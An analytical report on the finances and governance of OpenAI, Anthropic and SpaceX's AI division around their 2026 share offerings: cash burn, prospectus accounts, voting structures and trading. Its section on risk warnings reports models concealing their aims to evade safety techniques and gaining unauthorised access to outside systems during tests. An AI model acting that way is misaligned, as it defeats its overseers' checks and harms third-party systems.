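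However, the plan for 2027 depends on revenue tripling. If revenue stayed at the November pace of $50bn a year and OpenAI spent as much as it intended, it would take in $55bn less than forecast and burn about $95bn. Its cash would fall to about $15bn by the end of 2027, or $26bn with the $11bn it received in November. OpenAI would get through the year, but it would need a very large sum soon afterwards, when its growth had stopped. In practice it would spend less, because serving fewer customers takes less computing, but its fixed contracts limit how much it could save.

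The longer-term need had also grown. In late 2025 OpenAI reportedly expected to burn another $115bn before making a profit. According to Dina, a July 2026 presentation put the total for 2026 to 2030 at $278bn. Subtracting the December forecasts for 2026 and 2027 leaves $193bn for 2028 to 2030. With $70bn in hand at the start of 2028, OpenAI would run out in early 2029 and need roughly $120bn more by the end of 2030. That shortfall is close to the size of the spring round, and the $11bn OpenAI raised in November covers less than a tenth of it.

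Borrowing is unlikely to fill much of that gap yet. OpenAI planned to use the debt markets, but no major agency had given it a credit rating, and borrowing without one is expensive.

The Economist's claim that OpenAI had little choice but to go public was wrong about 2026. In June, OpenAI turned down a listing at a valuation below $1 trillion. It kept enough cash for more than two years at its planned rate of spending, and it sold some shares privately at a better price than its IPO target.

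The claim is much more plausible for 2027 or 2028. Private investors were cautious in the autumn, so it looks doubtful that OpenAI could raise another $120bn from them unless Amazon, Nvidia or SoftBank again provided most of it. OpenAI now aims to list in the first half of 2027, which would let it sell shares while it still had a large reserve. If it postpones again and sales remain flat, it will be much less able to refuse a low price.

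## What the prospectuses disclosed about the spending

Before SpaceX and Anthropic filed, outsiders had to judge their spending from leaks, press estimates and other companies' filings. Cape Fear Advisors counted 999 documents in the SEC's database that named Anthropic between 1 January and 17 July 2026, none of them from Anthropic. Some leaks were fairly accurate. According to *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026), Anthropic reportedly expected in May that its second-quarter revenue would be $10.9bn and that it would make its first operating profit that quarter. It later reported revenue of $11.6bn and a profit of $974m. The prospectuses gave all investors the same, far more detailed figures and made people legally responsible for them.

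### What a company must reveal, and who is liable

Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company selling shares to the public must provide audited annual accounts, name its largest shareholders, discuss known trends and large future payments, and attach its most important contracts, though it can black out some sensitive terms. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that the company must also publish its confidential drafts along with the prospectus.

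The SEC's staff check whether a prospectus makes the required disclosures, but they don't vouch for its contents. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus carries the standard warning that no regulator has passed judgement on its accuracy.

Liability does more to keep companies honest. If a prospectus contains an important false statement or misleading omission, people who bought the shares can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. They can also sue the directors, the executives who signed, the underwriters and, for the audited accounts, the auditors. All of these except the company can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly. Anthropic had 22 banks as underwriters, and each had a reason to check its claims.

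Suppose a buyer paid Anthropic's IPO price of $83 and the shares fell to $60 after a false statement came to light. The buyer could claim up to $23 a share, less any part of the fall that had another cause. Claims on all 1.127bn shares in the offering could reach $26bn. But investors have to show that their shares came from the IPO, which gets difficult once insiders start selling their own shares on the same exchange.

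After listing, a company must publish accounts every quarter and an audited report every year, and announce certain major events within four business days. Investors who sue over these reports usually have to prove that the company knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. The same standard applies to private share sales, so OpenAI can't legally lie to its private investors. But it can choose what to show them and keep that information from everyone else.

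Regular reports can reveal things that a prospectus didn't. Accounting rules require a listed company to report any customer that provides at least 10% of its revenue, though not the customer's name. This is how investors learned that SpaceX got more than a third of its third-quarter revenue from one customer. Investors who bought Anthropic shares in November will have to wait longer, because its first regular report covers all of 2026 and is due by the end of March 2027.

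### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's revenue was $41m in 2023, $386m in 2024 and $4.6bn in 2025, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). The table continues into 2026 with figures from Dina, Franzen's *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (2026), and *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra.

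| | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.6bn | $16.3bn | $17.0bn |
| Compute and infrastructure | $7.3bn | $8.9bn | $9.9bn |
| Other operating expenses | $5.3bn | $8.0bn | $7.7bn |
| **Operating loss** | **$8.1bn** | **$0.7bn** | **$0.6bn** |
| Change in value of notes and similar financing | About $34bn | $72.4bn | $21.9bn |
| **Net loss** | **$42.0bn** | **$80.7bn** | **$23.3bn** |

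In 2025, compute and infrastructure made up 58% of Anthropic's $12.65bn of operating expenses. The company lost $1.76 per dollar of revenue that year, compared with $1.60 for OpenAI. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic lost only four cents per dollar of revenue, so its finances had been much healthier for less than a year when it listed.

The other operating expenses in the first half included $3.15bn for staff and $3.17bn for sales, marketing and partnerships. Sacra warns against treating the difference between revenue and compute as a profit margin on sales, because the compute line also covers training and research. Kahn's $2.4bn figure for serving customers is more useful for estimating that margin. It equals about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, and the rest of the compute bill adds another 40 cents. Selling Claude therefore looks very profitable if the cost of developing better versions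 is excluded.

Anthropic lost about $1.7bn on its operations in the first quarter and made $974m in the second, the last quarter covered by its original prospectus. A week later, the company added its third-quarter results, which showed a return to a loss and a slowdown in revenue growth from 144% to 47%. Rijo notes that these 2026 accounts are unaudited. If the SEC had already allowed companies to report only twice a year, investors might have seen a small loss for the first half and missed the shift from loss to profit within it.

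Growth slowed partly because of price cuts. New model versions and contractual discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600m compared with the second quarter, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). That was about 5% of second-quarter revenue, and higher usage more than made up for it.

### Why a rising valuation produced a loss

Anthropic's $80.7bn half-year loss was one of the largest any company has ever reported. About 90% of it came from the rising value of convertible notes and similar financing, so the loss is a poor measure of the company's spending.

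Suppose a company borrows $100m by selling notes that convert into 10m shares, which are worth $10 each at the time. A year later, investors are paying $40 a share, so the noteholders can claim shares worth $400m. The company raises the debt in its accounts from $100m to $400m and reports a loss of $300m, though it hasn't paid out any cash. When the notes convert, the company hands over the shares and the debt disappears.

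The loss reflects a real cost to the other shareholders. If the company had waited and sold shares at $40, it could have raised the same $100m with 2.5m shares instead of 10m. But that cost comes from raising money early, when the company was worth less, and has nothing to do with whether selling AI is profitable.

The jump in Anthropic's valuation between its February and May rounds explains most of the charge. Franzen reports that the accounts also include $8.7bn of other non-cash charges related to Anthropic's financing. Amazon, the other party to the deal, recorded the rise as a gain.

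Commentators drew opposite conclusions from the same accounts. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reported a loss of $104bn for the first nine months, $94bn of it from this adjustment, and said profit was still elusive. Mowshowitz called Anthropic profitable, pointing to its positive cash flow, and dismissed the charge because the notes had in effect already converted. The operating result falls between these readings. Anthropic came close to breaking even over the nine months, losing $1.26bn on revenue of $33.2bn.

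### What the adjusted profit leaves out

Anthropic also reported an adjusted operating profit of $1.62bn for the first half. Companies can publish adjusted figures if they show how they calculated them from the official ones. Anthropic started with its operating loss of $693m and added back $2.3bn of share-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions.

Neither item uses cash, but share-based pay is a real expense. An engineer who receives $500,000 in shares would otherwise want more salary, and issuing those shares leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company. Excluding the charitable contributions, which match employees' donations, is easier to justify because Anthropic could stop making them without losing customers. In the third quarter, the contributions came to $2.0bn and adjusted profit was about $2.5bn, which implies roughly $1.1bn of share-based pay. Excluding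 only the contributions would give an operating profit of about $1.4bn.

Anthropic did not exclude any training costs from its adjusted profit. Adjusted profit grew by only about $0.3bn between the second and third quarters while revenue grew by $5.4bn, so the extra compute was expensive even by this favorable measure.

Anthropic's cash flow looked even better, with operations bringing in $3.9bn in the first half, compared with an outflow of $1.5bn a year earlier. The company attributed the improvement partly to the timing of payments from customers and to suppliers. If a customer pays $10m in June for a service that Anthropic provides in July, the cash is counted in the first half but the cost of providing the service falls in the second. Some of the $3.9bn may therefore have come at the expense of cash flow in later months, although operations brought in another $2.7bn or so in the third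 quarter.

### Sales through other companies' clouds

Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). Gross and net reporting of these sales give different revenue but the same profit. For example, if a customer pays $100 for Claude through a marketplace and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and a $20 expense under gross reporting, or $80 of revenue under net reporting.

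The choice depends on which company controls the service before the customer gets it. If Anthropic does, it is the "principal" and reports the gross amount. If the cloud company buys access and resells it, Anthropic reports only what the cloud company pays. In June, Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* predicted that the SEC and large investors would examine the choice closely.

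The anonymous *Private Company Research Note*, which is weak evidence, says Anthropic reports these sales gross, before deducting the cloud companies' cut. That cut would probably fall under sales, marketing and partnerships, which cost $3.17bn in the first half. Even if all of that went to the cloud companies, net revenue would have been $13.1bn, about a fifth below the reported $16.3bn. If they took a 20% cut on half of all sales, net revenue would have been only a tenth below the reported figure.

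Buyers in the IPO paid about 22 times annualised revenue. If net revenue was a tenth lower, they paid more than 24 times. The difference matters most in comparisons with OpenAI, because two companies with identical sales can report different revenue.

Annualised revenue figures can also mislead. Anthropic had annualised revenue of about $9bn at the end of 2025, but its revenue for the year was half that, because its monthly revenue had been much lower in January. Both numbers are accurate, but the public mostly saw the larger one before the prospectus.

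### A few large customers and three powerful partners

Dina reports that two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, the top five customers together provided about 25%, and none exceeded 10%. The top five provided 21% of third-quarter revenue, which implies that their share fell from roughly 29% in the first half.

Customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over 12 months provided 74% of Anthropic's revenue, and about 40m smaller ones provided the rest. Net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were now spending nine times as much in total, so most of their spending was new. Contracted future revenue had risen to only $13.8bn by September, less than Anthropic had just earned in one quarter.

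Large customers can switch to other providers. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, a legal software company, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic released a competing legal product.

Anthropic's dependence on the three cloud companies is harder to reduce. When a hospital buys Claude through Amazon, Amazon may take a cut of the sale, and Anthropic may then pay Amazon for the computers that run Claude. Amazon also gains if Claude succeeds because it owns Anthropic shares, but it could also sell the hospital its own AI models. Google and Microsoft also invest in Anthropic, supply it with computing, sell Claude and compete with it.

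These overlapping interests give the cloud companies good reasons to help Anthropic and a lot of power over it. Anthropic said it had previously wanted more computing than cloud providers were willing to supply. It also warned that missing certain payments could put it in default on other agreements. One equipment lease requires about $125.2bn in rent over five years, so a dispute over a single contract could affect the rest of the company's finances.

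### Warnings to investors about AI itself

In September, while investors were still waiting for Anthropic's prospectus, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) asked how the company's lawyers would address the risk of human extinction. An Anthropic employee had just put the odds of extinction from AI above 10%. According to The State of AI, the disclosure would be expensive whether it was frank or mild. A frank warning would give opposing lawyers and short sellers a document to quote, while a mild one could bring shareholder lawsuits if things went wrong.

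Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The risk section took up 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages. The company wrote that its models might act harmfully on a large scale without human involvement, and that they had become better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their aims. It might therefore become less able to measure whether they were behaving as intended. Since the models also write much of Anthropic's code and do some of its safety research, a badly behaved one could undermine the work meant to detect such behavior. Anthropic also warned that the insurance industry might not be able to cover the worst accidents.

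Nolan called these perhaps the wildest risk disclosures ever made before an IPO, while Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was playing down the danger. They were applying different standards, since the warnings are extreme for a prospectus but mild for Anthropic, whose chief executive has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10–25%. The word "could" can describe a 25% chance or one in a million, so an investor can't use the warning to work out what the shares are worth.

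The prospectus also described actual incidents in which Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. American courts have let investors sue companies that presented a risk as hypothetical after it had already happened, which gives companies a strong reason to mention such incidents. But Anthropic had already published a report on 9 October about unintended actions its models had taken on real websites, so the law was not its only reason to disclose.

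More unusually, Anthropic disclosed that an estimated 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. That is $1.7bn–2.3bn, more than its operating loss for the period. The estimate therefore indicates how much revenue strict enforcement could cost. Both investors and outsiders concerned about misuse can track whether the percentage falls.

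Securities law also pushed Anthropic to keep the document up to date. In its amendment of 2 November, the company added that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI, Rijo reports. The definition comes from its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy requiring stronger safeguards for more capable models. A company writing only a voluntary safety report could have waited months to disclose this.

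The legal protection, though, covers only facts that matter to an investor's decision, and the remedy is compensation for shareholders who lost money. A company doesn't have to show that its models are safe before selling shares. Lawyers also have good reason to list every conceivable danger in vague terms, because a warning makes it harder for investors to sue later. A prospectus shows which statements executives were willing to be sued over, but a voluntary report with test results is usually much more informative about what a model can do.

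Some of the more ordinary risks disclosed may affect revenue sooner. In October, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded information from Anthropic about privacy and product safety. The Pentagon had also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow some military and surveillance uses of its models, and Anthropic was challenging the label in court. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September.

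### SpaceX's AI division

SpaceX's prospectus contained the first public accounts for xAI, combined with the social network X.

| | 2024 | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2.6bn | $3.2bn | $0.8bn |
| Operating loss | $1.6bn | $6.4bn | $2.5bn |
| Loss per dollar of revenue | $0.60 | $2.00 | $3.06 |

The division's loss quadrupled in 2025 while its revenue grew by less than a quarter, and in early 2026 revenue was no higher than the 2025 average. Much of that revenue did not come from AI. Tunguz lists X's advertising alongside subscriptions and computing as the division's sources of income. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) noted that first-quarter revenue was about a third less than Twitter, X's predecessor, had once made in a quarter on its own.

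The division's revenue grew by about $580m in 2025. Subscriptions to X and Grok accounted for $365m of the increase, advertising for $116m and data licensing for $88m. SpaceX didn't separate Grok's subscriptions from X's, so investors couldn't tell how many people were paying for the chatbot and how many for extra features on the social network.

The newsletter theinnovationattorney noted that SpaceX also did not disclose what businesses paid to use xAI's models directly or how much of its one gigawatt of computing was in use. The division had 550m monthly users but 6.3m paying subscribers, about 1.1%. By the newsletter's count, AI took up 47% of the prospectus's description of the business, though it produced about 17% of revenue in 2025.

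The gap in the accounts became more important after the IPO, because SpaceX began collecting billions of dollars in rent from Anthropic. If that rent counts as AI revenue, the division could look much healthier even if Grok gained no customers. SpaceX would then be succeeding at renting to AI developers, which is a good business but different from the one xAI's investors originally funded.

### Questions the filings answered and left open

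By the summer, analysts had listed what they wanted to know. *Anthropic* (Rolfes, 2026) listed the profit margin on sales first. 22V Research wanted to see training costs, the mix of customers and the average price of a million tokens, the small pieces of text that developers charge for.

| Question | What the filings showed |
|---|---|
| Is Anthropic losing money on its operations? | Yes, but only $1.3bn in nine months |
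| Do its operations bring in cash? | Yes, $6.6bn in nine months |
| How much has it promised to spend? | About $900bn, plus contracts without a fixed value |
| Does it depend on a few customers? | Less than in 2025, with five providing about 25% of revenue |
| Are its prices falling? | Yes, with cuts costing about $600m in one quarter |
| What does each new model cost? | Only total compute spending |
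| How much does Grok earn? | Only a figure combined with X |
| How long will the chips stay useful? | No filing could settle this |

Anthropic left the total for its computing commitments blank in the first public version of its prospectus, as Rijo (2026) noted in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*. It filled in the figure a week later, before it set a price for the shares.

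The cost of each model is the most valuable missing number. Anthropic spent about $6.5bn in the first half on compute for purposes other than serving customers, but that figure combines finished models, failed experiments and work on models that customers won't see until 2027. Suppose a developer spends $3bn on a model that earns $6bn after the cost of serving customers, then $9bn on a successor that earns $12bn. Both models make $3bn, but the return on each dollar of training has fallen from $2 to $1.33. Combined accounts can obscure this decline for a long time, especially while revenue is growing quickly. Developers have an understandable reason not to publish the cost of each model, because competitors would want that information too.

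The useful life of chips affects SpaceX most directly, because it owns so many of them. A company spreads the cost of a chip over the years it expects to use the chip. If SpaceX has $20bn of AI chips, the yearly cost is $4bn when spread over five years but $6.7bn over three. The $2.7bn difference is more than the AI division lost in the first quarter. A company's accounts can show how many years it assumed, but nobody knows how much customers will pay in 2030 to use a chip made in 2026. Anthropic faces the same uncertainty with the Broadcom equipment it leases, because the leases last five years even if much better chips arrive after two.

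Whether the spending will pay off depends mostly on future revenue, which companies tend not to forecast in detail in an IPO prospectus. American law protects listed companies from many lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, as long as they include suitable warnings, but the protection doesn't cover IPOs. Private investors often do get detailed forecasts. Anthropic had told its private backers that it might break even in 2028, and OpenAI gave its own a revenue forecast for 2027. The prospectuses did, however, give public buyers a much better account of past spending than private investors had received.

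## Whether shareholders can restrain the spending

Better accounts restrain a company only if investors can act on them. Shareholders who think Anthropic or SpaceX is buying too much computing can sell their shares, vote against directors or sue, and analysts and short sellers can argue that the shares are overpriced. But the founders of both companies hold a majority of the votes, so the main source of pressure is the share price, which matters most when a company needs to sell more shares.

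### Who controls the votes

Shareholders rarely vote on computing contracts. Executives negotiate them and the board may have to approve them, so shareholders who object usually have to replace the directors. At most listed companies, a fund with a few per cent of the shares can try this by persuading other large investors to vote with it.

Anthropic has made it almost impossible for shareholders to restrain its spending. The public could buy only Class A shares. The table draws on the company's prospectus and on *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

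| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
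| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders' candidate for the board would win even if every other Class A holder voted against them. Anthropic also keeps the Class F share of the vote at 50.1% however many new shares it issues. The founders needed this voting share because they own fairly little of the company. Dario Amodei has about 2%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, and all seven together have roughly 13%. They have each pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which would leave them with about 2.5% of the company and 50.1% of the votes.

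Public shareholders would have real influence if the founders disagreed. When most of the founders can't agree, the Class F votes are split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. The special share also disappears if fewer than three of the seven remain in the founders' company for 90 days.

Even the founders can't choose most of Anthropic's directors, because that power belongs to the trust. Its trustees, who include former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, have no financial interest in Anthropic. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust at first elected one of five directors and was due to elect three as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which is presumably one purpose of the Class E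 shares.

SpaceX's arrangement is simpler and gives one person more power. Its Class A shares have one vote each and its Class B shares have ten. Musk owned 12.3% of Class A and 93.6% of Class B before the IPO, which gave him 85.1% of the votes, according to investingLive's *SpaceX files for Nasdaq IPO with Musk retaining 85.1% voting control* (2026). Those percentages imply that the shares SpaceX sold in June, 4.9% of the company, carried only about 1% of the votes.

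Musk's control is also likely to last. Sen, Kerber and McGee reported that Class B shares turn into Class A when their owner sells them, and that only Musk, his family and certain entities can receive new ones. Musk's share of the votes therefore tends to rise when other Class B holders sell. Only Class B holders can remove him as chief executive or chairman, so in practice his removal would require his own votes.

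### The charge of entrenchment

Three of America's largest public pension investors objected to SpaceX's governance before it listed. In a letter of 13 May, the comptrollers of New York state and New York City and the Californian pension fund CalPERS criticised six features of the company, according to The Texas Lawbook. These included the lasting extra votes, the limits on removing Musk, and his serving as chief executive, chief technology officer and chairman while running several other companies. SOC Investment Group, which advises union pension funds, warned that investors would lose "seemingly all of the accountability mechanisms" of modern corporate governance, National Law Review reported.

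Anthropic faced a milder version of the same complaint. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) argued that the company's structure could protect long-term research from demands for quick returns but would also concentrate authority in a small group. According to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, the structure was meant partly to provide protection from outside shareholders.

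Anthropic argues that ordinary shareholder control would be wrong for a company whose products could harm people who own none of its shares. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. For example, the board can weigh the wider dangers of releasing an AI system against the profit. But Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that this legal form permits directors to consider the public but doesn't make them answerable to it. Anthropic created the trust to fill that gap.

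This is a reasonable answer to concerns about safety, but it is less reassuring to investors worried about wasteful spending, because the trustees lose nothing if Anthropic signs contracts that are bad for shareholders.

SpaceX has no equivalent of the trust, but it disclosed Musk's powers before the sale, and investors bought the shares anyway. Musk also has the most to lose if the spending goes wrong, since the filing's percentages imply that he held about half of all SpaceX shares, including restricted shares that may never fully vest.

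Investors increasingly accept such terms. According to Jay Ritter's data, cited by Lichtenberg, 41% of American IPOs in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Technology companies with several classes beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But founders of the most promising companies can demand the most control, so these figures don't show that founder control improves returns.

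### What a lower share price would change

A fall in the share price affects a company's spending mostly when the company next raises money, because it must sell a larger stake to raise the same amount. The fall doesn't reduce the cash the company already has.

Anthropic can ignore pressure from shareholders for a while because it probably ended November with close to $250bn. SpaceX will need investors' money sooner. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent about $19.6bn on long-lived assets and earned $8.8bn before interest, tax, depreciation and some other costs, which left a gap of nearly $11bn. If SpaceX repaid its reported $20bn bridge loan from the IPO money, the remaining $66bn would cover about six such quarters. Musk can't lose a shareholder vote, but by the end of 2027 he may well have to offer investors terms they like.

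A falling share price could also restrain spending through its effect on staff. Anthropic's share-based pay ran at roughly $4.4bn a year in the third quarter. At the IPO price of $83, that is about 53m shares, or 0.4% of the company. If the price halved, Anthropic would have to issue 0.8% of the company each year to pay its staff the same amount, which is manageable. The greater danger is that people whose existing shares had lost half their value would leave for a competitor. A chief executive who feared this might avoid contracts that investors disliked, but might equally sign more of them to keep up with that competitor.

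The founders also have their own money at stake. Each of Anthropic's seven founders owns about 240m Class A shares, so a $10 fall in the share price would cost each $2.4bn on paper. Their pledges to give most of this money away probably weaken their incentive to protect the share price.

### Lawsuits over the spending

American courts rarely second-guess a business decision that directors made honestly and with reasonable care. A shareholder who sued Anthropic merely for leasing too many chips would almost certainly lose. The case would be stronger if the company had misled investors about the cost or the demand, so lawsuits mainly discourage false statements about spending.

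SpaceX has limited even those cases. It requires arbitration for many claims, so a private tribunal decides them instead of a court, and it bans investors from combining their claims in a class action. Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX becomes the first major IPO issuer to implement the SEC’s new* (2026) called the full set of restrictions among the most comprehensive that any major company had adopted at its IPO.

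Suppose 100,000 small investors each lost $5,000 because of a misleading statement. None could sensibly hire lawyers and experts to recover $5,000. A class action would combine their claims into a $500m case that a law firm would take on. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), the pension investors argued that ruling out class actions would protect SpaceX from the deterrent effect of lawsuits.

Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026) describes SpaceX's system as a close copy of ordinary federal litigation without the class action. A large fund, such as a pension fund that lost $200m, could therefore still bring its own claim.

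Shareholders can also sue directors on the company's behalf, in a derivative action. For most such cases, SpaceX requires a plaintiff to hold 3% of the company, as Texas law allows. At SpaceX's mid-November value of about $1.95trn, a 3% stake is worth nearly $60bn, more than almost any investor other than Musk could hold.

### Analysts and short sellers

An analyst who thinks a company is overspending can publish a lower estimate of what its shares are worth. If enough investors agree, the share price falls and new capital becomes more expensive. KeyBanc, one of the first independent banks to cover SpaceX, put little such pressure on the company's data centre spending. It gave SpaceX a neutral rating with no price target because it thought the share price already reflected much of the company's potential.

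Banks also have a reason to soften their criticism of a company whose next share sale they hope to manage. By convention, banks that underwrite an IPO wait about 25 days before publishing research on the company, so analysts at Anthropic's 22 underwriters had probably published none by 4 December.

Short sellers have the opposite incentive. They borrow shares, sell them and hope to buy them back for less, so they can profit from finding bad news that others have missed. After a small offering, few shares are available to borrow, and prices can jump. Anthropic closed at $81.91 on 24 November (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*). Someone who sold the stock short at that price would have lost 30% by 30 November, even if they were right that Anthropic was buying too much computing.

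### What the contracts put out of reach

Even if shareholders won control of Anthropic, most of its spending commitments would still bind the new board. Of the $895.4bn of commitments the company reported in early November, about three-quarters were firm and about $214bn were less firm.

Once a company has signed a take-or-pay contract, restraint saves very little. Suppose a new board thought a $10bn-a-year contract was twice as large as the company needed. The company could use half the capacity, but it would still owe the $10bn. Because using the rest would cost almost nothing extra, the company would do better to train another model or cut prices to attract customers.

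Shareholders could still discourage new contracts and press Anthropic to end its SpaceX agreements, which cost up to $37bn a year. But after June, Anthropic signed or amended agreements with about $245bn in minimum payments, mostly before its shares began trading on an exchange.

SpaceX has more freedom to change its spending plans because it owns its data centres. It can order fewer chips next quarter, although it can't recover money already spent. Shareholders would therefore have more to gain by restraining SpaceX, but they have almost no votes there.

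### How listed companies invest

Economists disagree about whether being publicly listed makes companies invest less. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) compared listed American companies with private ones of similar size in the same industries. The private companies invested roughly twice as much relative to their assets, and their investment responded more than three times as strongly to new opportunities, measured mainly by sales growth.

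Private companies might differ from listed ones in other ways, so the researchers also followed a small group that had gone public only to let existing owners sell. These companies became less responsive to opportunities after listing. The difference in responsiveness between listed and private companies was largest in industries where share prices react most to earnings news, which fits the idea that managers hold back investment to protect the next quarter's profit.

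*Do Private Firms Invest Differently than Public Firms?* (Gilje and Taillard, 2016) found the opposite among natural gas producers, using data on 74,670 individual drilling projects in the United States. Comparing companies in one industry removes many of the differences that could mislead a broader study. Private producers drilled less than listed ones in response to new opportunities. They adjusted their drilling when wells were cheap, but when shale gas made expensive new wells worthwhile, they tended to sell the projects to listed companies. The most likely reason is that listed companies could raise the money more easily.

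The gas study is the better guide to AI developers. Most private companies in the broader study were small and had few very expensive projects, whereas data centres, like shale wells, need a great deal of money at the start. Founder control should also weaken the pressure for quick profits that Asker and colleagues found, because nobody can dismiss Musk over a bad quarter. On this evidence, going public is more likely to raise spending on compute than to restrain it.

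Going public may change what a company spends its money on. In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, Bernstein (2015) compared companies that completed an IPO with companies that filed for one and then withdrew. Companies that withdraw may have worse prospects, so he used Nasdaq movements in the two months after each filing to separate the effect of going public from those differences. A fall in the index makes a company more likely to withdraw but has little to do with the quality of its research.

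After going public, companies produced about as many patents, but other inventors cited those patents about 40% less than expected had the companies stayed private. Skilled inventors were more likely to leave, and those who stayed produced less valuable work. The companies partly made up for this by buying outside technology. SpaceX's purchase of Cursor fits this pattern, but it is weak evidence because it is a single deal planned before the IPO. If Anthropic is similar, its shareholders may have more reason to worry about researchers leaving than about cautious spending.

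### SpaceX's results since June

In the third quarter, SpaceX reported its first operating profit since it listed (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). Its AI revenue overtook Starlink's, reaching $7.6bn, more than twice what the AI division had earned in all of 2025. About two-thirds of that AI revenue probably came from one customer, reportedly Anthropic.

Earnings were 35 cents a share, when analysts had expected 13 cents, and revenue was 13% above their forecast. Investors bid the shares up from $147.79 to $157.59 in after-hours trading on 20 October, according to *Earnings call transcript* (2026).

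Shareholders seemed less interested in the cost. SpaceX's capital spending exceeded its revenue by $5bn, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Spending Tops Revenue by $5 Billion* (2026), and nearly equalled the total for the whole of 2025. The article also reports that the shares fell 2.2% between 10 and 12 November, an ordinary movement for such a volatile stock. When Anthropic listed on 19 November, the Associated Press put SpaceX's market value at about $1.95trn, compared with $2.1trn after SpaceX's first day of trading.

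Investors therefore tolerated heavy AI spending in a quarter when profit beat expectations and a large customer was paying for much of the capacity. A quarter in which spending rose and revenue fell short of expectations would be a better test, and could come as early as 2027 if Anthropic cancels its rental agreements. In that case, pressure from Anthropic's shareholders to save money would restrain SpaceX more than SpaceX's own shareholders could.

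### Anthropic's first weeks of trading

Anthropic's shares fell below the offer price within a week and then reached record highs.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Compared with the IPO price |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November, IPO price | $83.00 | – |
| 19 November, first close | $97.17 | 17% higher |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 | 1% lower |
| Lowest price that week | $73.85 | 11% lower |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | 28% higher |
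| 4 December | About $120 | About 45% higher |

Anthropic's shares had dropped below their $83 IPO price before the market opened on 24 November, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026). Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* that one analyst called the fall "the real price discovery", while the investment firms Canaccord, Oppenheimer and Wedbush stayed positive. Nearly 500,000 options contracts had traded by noon that day, with traders split over whether the shares would fall further or recover. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) couldn't identify a clear cause.

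By 30 November Anthropic's shares had closed above $100 for the first time, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). Forlini put them about 45% above the IPO price on 4 December. From their low to that date, the value of Anthropic's existing shares rose by roughly $600bn.

New information about compute can hardly explain a swing of that size, since Anthropic had published its latest total for commitments on 10 November, before the IPO. Some of the movement probably had little to do with the company. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, mentions Jensen Huang's resignation from Nvidia the week before the listing and the coming change of control in Congress, where opponents of data centres had won seats. In early December, investors were also anticipating Anthropic's entry into the Nasdaq-100, according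 to *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026), a German market report. Index funds will then have to buy the shares.

Eleven days of trading are too few to tell investors' judgement from noise. If a share typically moves 8% a day, up or down at random, many of the rises and falls cancel out over ten daily moves, and the typical total change is 8% multiplied by the square root of ten, or about 25%. Anthropic's price on 4 December was about 24% above its first close, a rise that could easily happen to such a share without any news.

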